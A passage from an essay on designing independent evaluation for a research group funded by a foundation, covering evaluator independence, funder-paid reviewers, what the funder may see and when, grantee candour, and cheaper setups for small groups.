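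The evaluator also needs protection. Independent evaluators will not last long where the work puts their careers or livelihoods at risk, according to a chapter published by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office. The contract therefore pays the evaluator until the end of the grant even if the group closes, and neither side can end it over an unwelcome finding. The evaluator can see all the data and can go to the chair of the board if the director ignores a serious problem.

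The evaluator is still not a suitable judge of the group, because they helped to write the criteria, brought the engineer's suspicion to the lead, and set out the options for the review. *Mediating Social Change* (Szijarto, 2019) argues that calling such a person a "facilitator" implies neutrality and can hide how much they influence the work. Cabaj's interviewees disagreed about whether evaluators should judge at all. One insisted that judging merit is the whole job, while others would only help the team to reach its own judgment. The evaluator could reasonably decide whether a piece of evidence is good enough to act on, while the outside reviewers decide whether the work was worth paying for.

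The foundation should choose and pay those reviewers itself. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a similar change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit. The experiment randomly assigned auditors to half of 473 plants. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and an independent agency repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, their pay also depended on accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

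Duflo and colleagues tested all these changes together, so they can't say which one mattered most. A pollution reading is also much easier to check than an opinion about a research agenda. The closest equivalent to such a reading in this design is the experiment that the reviewers rerun. The reviewers may still be too kind to people they meet at conferences, so they should declare any connections before they start.

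### What the foundation may see

The group and the foundation agree on this in the first month, to avoid the trouble that USAID's early access to findings caused in Cambodia.

| When | What the foundation receives |
|---|---|
| Immediately | News of misconduct, or of the director or research lead leaving |
| Within two weeks | Log entries that start, extend or end an agenda, and the result of any test named in a stopping rule |
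| At renewal | The reviewers' reports, the frozen criteria and the full log |
| Never | Weekly notes, individual forecasts, and who said what in meetings |

The best argument against this arrangement is that any reporting to a funder makes people less candid. There is good evidence that grantees hold back. *A Failure to Communicate* (Winkelstein, 2018) describes a survey of more than 400 foundations and non-profits by Open Road Alliance, which funds projects that have run into trouble. Of the non-profits, 39% expected a project to hit a serious obstacle, but only 13% reported asking their funders for extra money when one did. About a third thought that asking would hurt their chances of future grants. The foundations said they approved 94% of such requests, so the fear may be exaggerated, though the groups that asked may have had the strongest cases. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *48% of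 Charity Leaders Say Foundations Are Oblivious to Their Needs* reports another survey, in which only 18% of non-profit leaders felt strongly that they could be candid with grantmakers about their challenges.

Both surveys are about charities, but researchers whose salaries depend on a renewal have the same reason to keep quiet. Delaying the reports only partly solves this. If people know that reviewers will eventually read the log, they may write it for the reviewers and discuss what they really think elsewhere. One of Cabaj's interviewees had run two parallel evaluations, one to fill in the funder's template and one for the team's own decisions. Another recalled officials quietly suggesting that a team fill in the form and not tell them what it was really doing.

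The rubric gives the group some reason to be honest, because a pivot gets a better grade when the log records disagreement and the best argument against the decision. The reviewers can also interview staff in private. If the entries become bland anyway, the foundation should ask for less. It could request only the dates, the test results and the frozen criteria, and accept a less certain grade for the pivot. The group would still benefit from frank discussions that the foundation never hears about.

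### Smaller groups

The full design is probably a waste of money for a group with less than about $1.2 million a year or fewer than about six researchers. The evaluator would cost a tenth of a $1.2 million annual budget and almost a quarter of a $500,000 one. In a group of four, everyone can guess who wrote which forecast, and the research lead can talk to everybody in a morning. One of Cabaj's interviewees doubted that an independent consultant could make a living from this work, because most of their clients were small non-profits.

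Suppose a group has four people and $800,000 a year. It can keep its own log, with one page for each decision about the agenda, and write its own criteria and stopping rule. A researcher from another organisation spends two days helping at the start and half a day a month asking awkward questions, for about $8,000 a year. The foundation pays one specialist $4,000 to grade the work every second year. The total averages about $10,000 a year, a little over 1% of the budget. The specialist can still give all three grades, but the foundation gets only one opinion, and nobody checks whether the log leaves out something important.

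Alternatively, four small groups could share the half-time evaluator for $30,000 each. The evaluator could then compare their progress. But each group would get about five hours a week, which may not be enough to earn people's trust, and competing groups may worry about their ideas leaking.

A larger group that isn't sure about the approach can pay for it in stages, as Patton recommends. Several of Cabaj's interviewees started with something small, such as a five-day pilot. Another agreed with a client on a spending limit, for example $250,000, and discussed each new piece of work before using the money. Two reported finishing under budget and returning money. At the rates used here, the first month's work would cost the 12-person group about $14,400. The group would then have its criteria, log and stopping rule and could continue without the evaluator, though in June the junior engineer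 would have had to tell the research lead herself.
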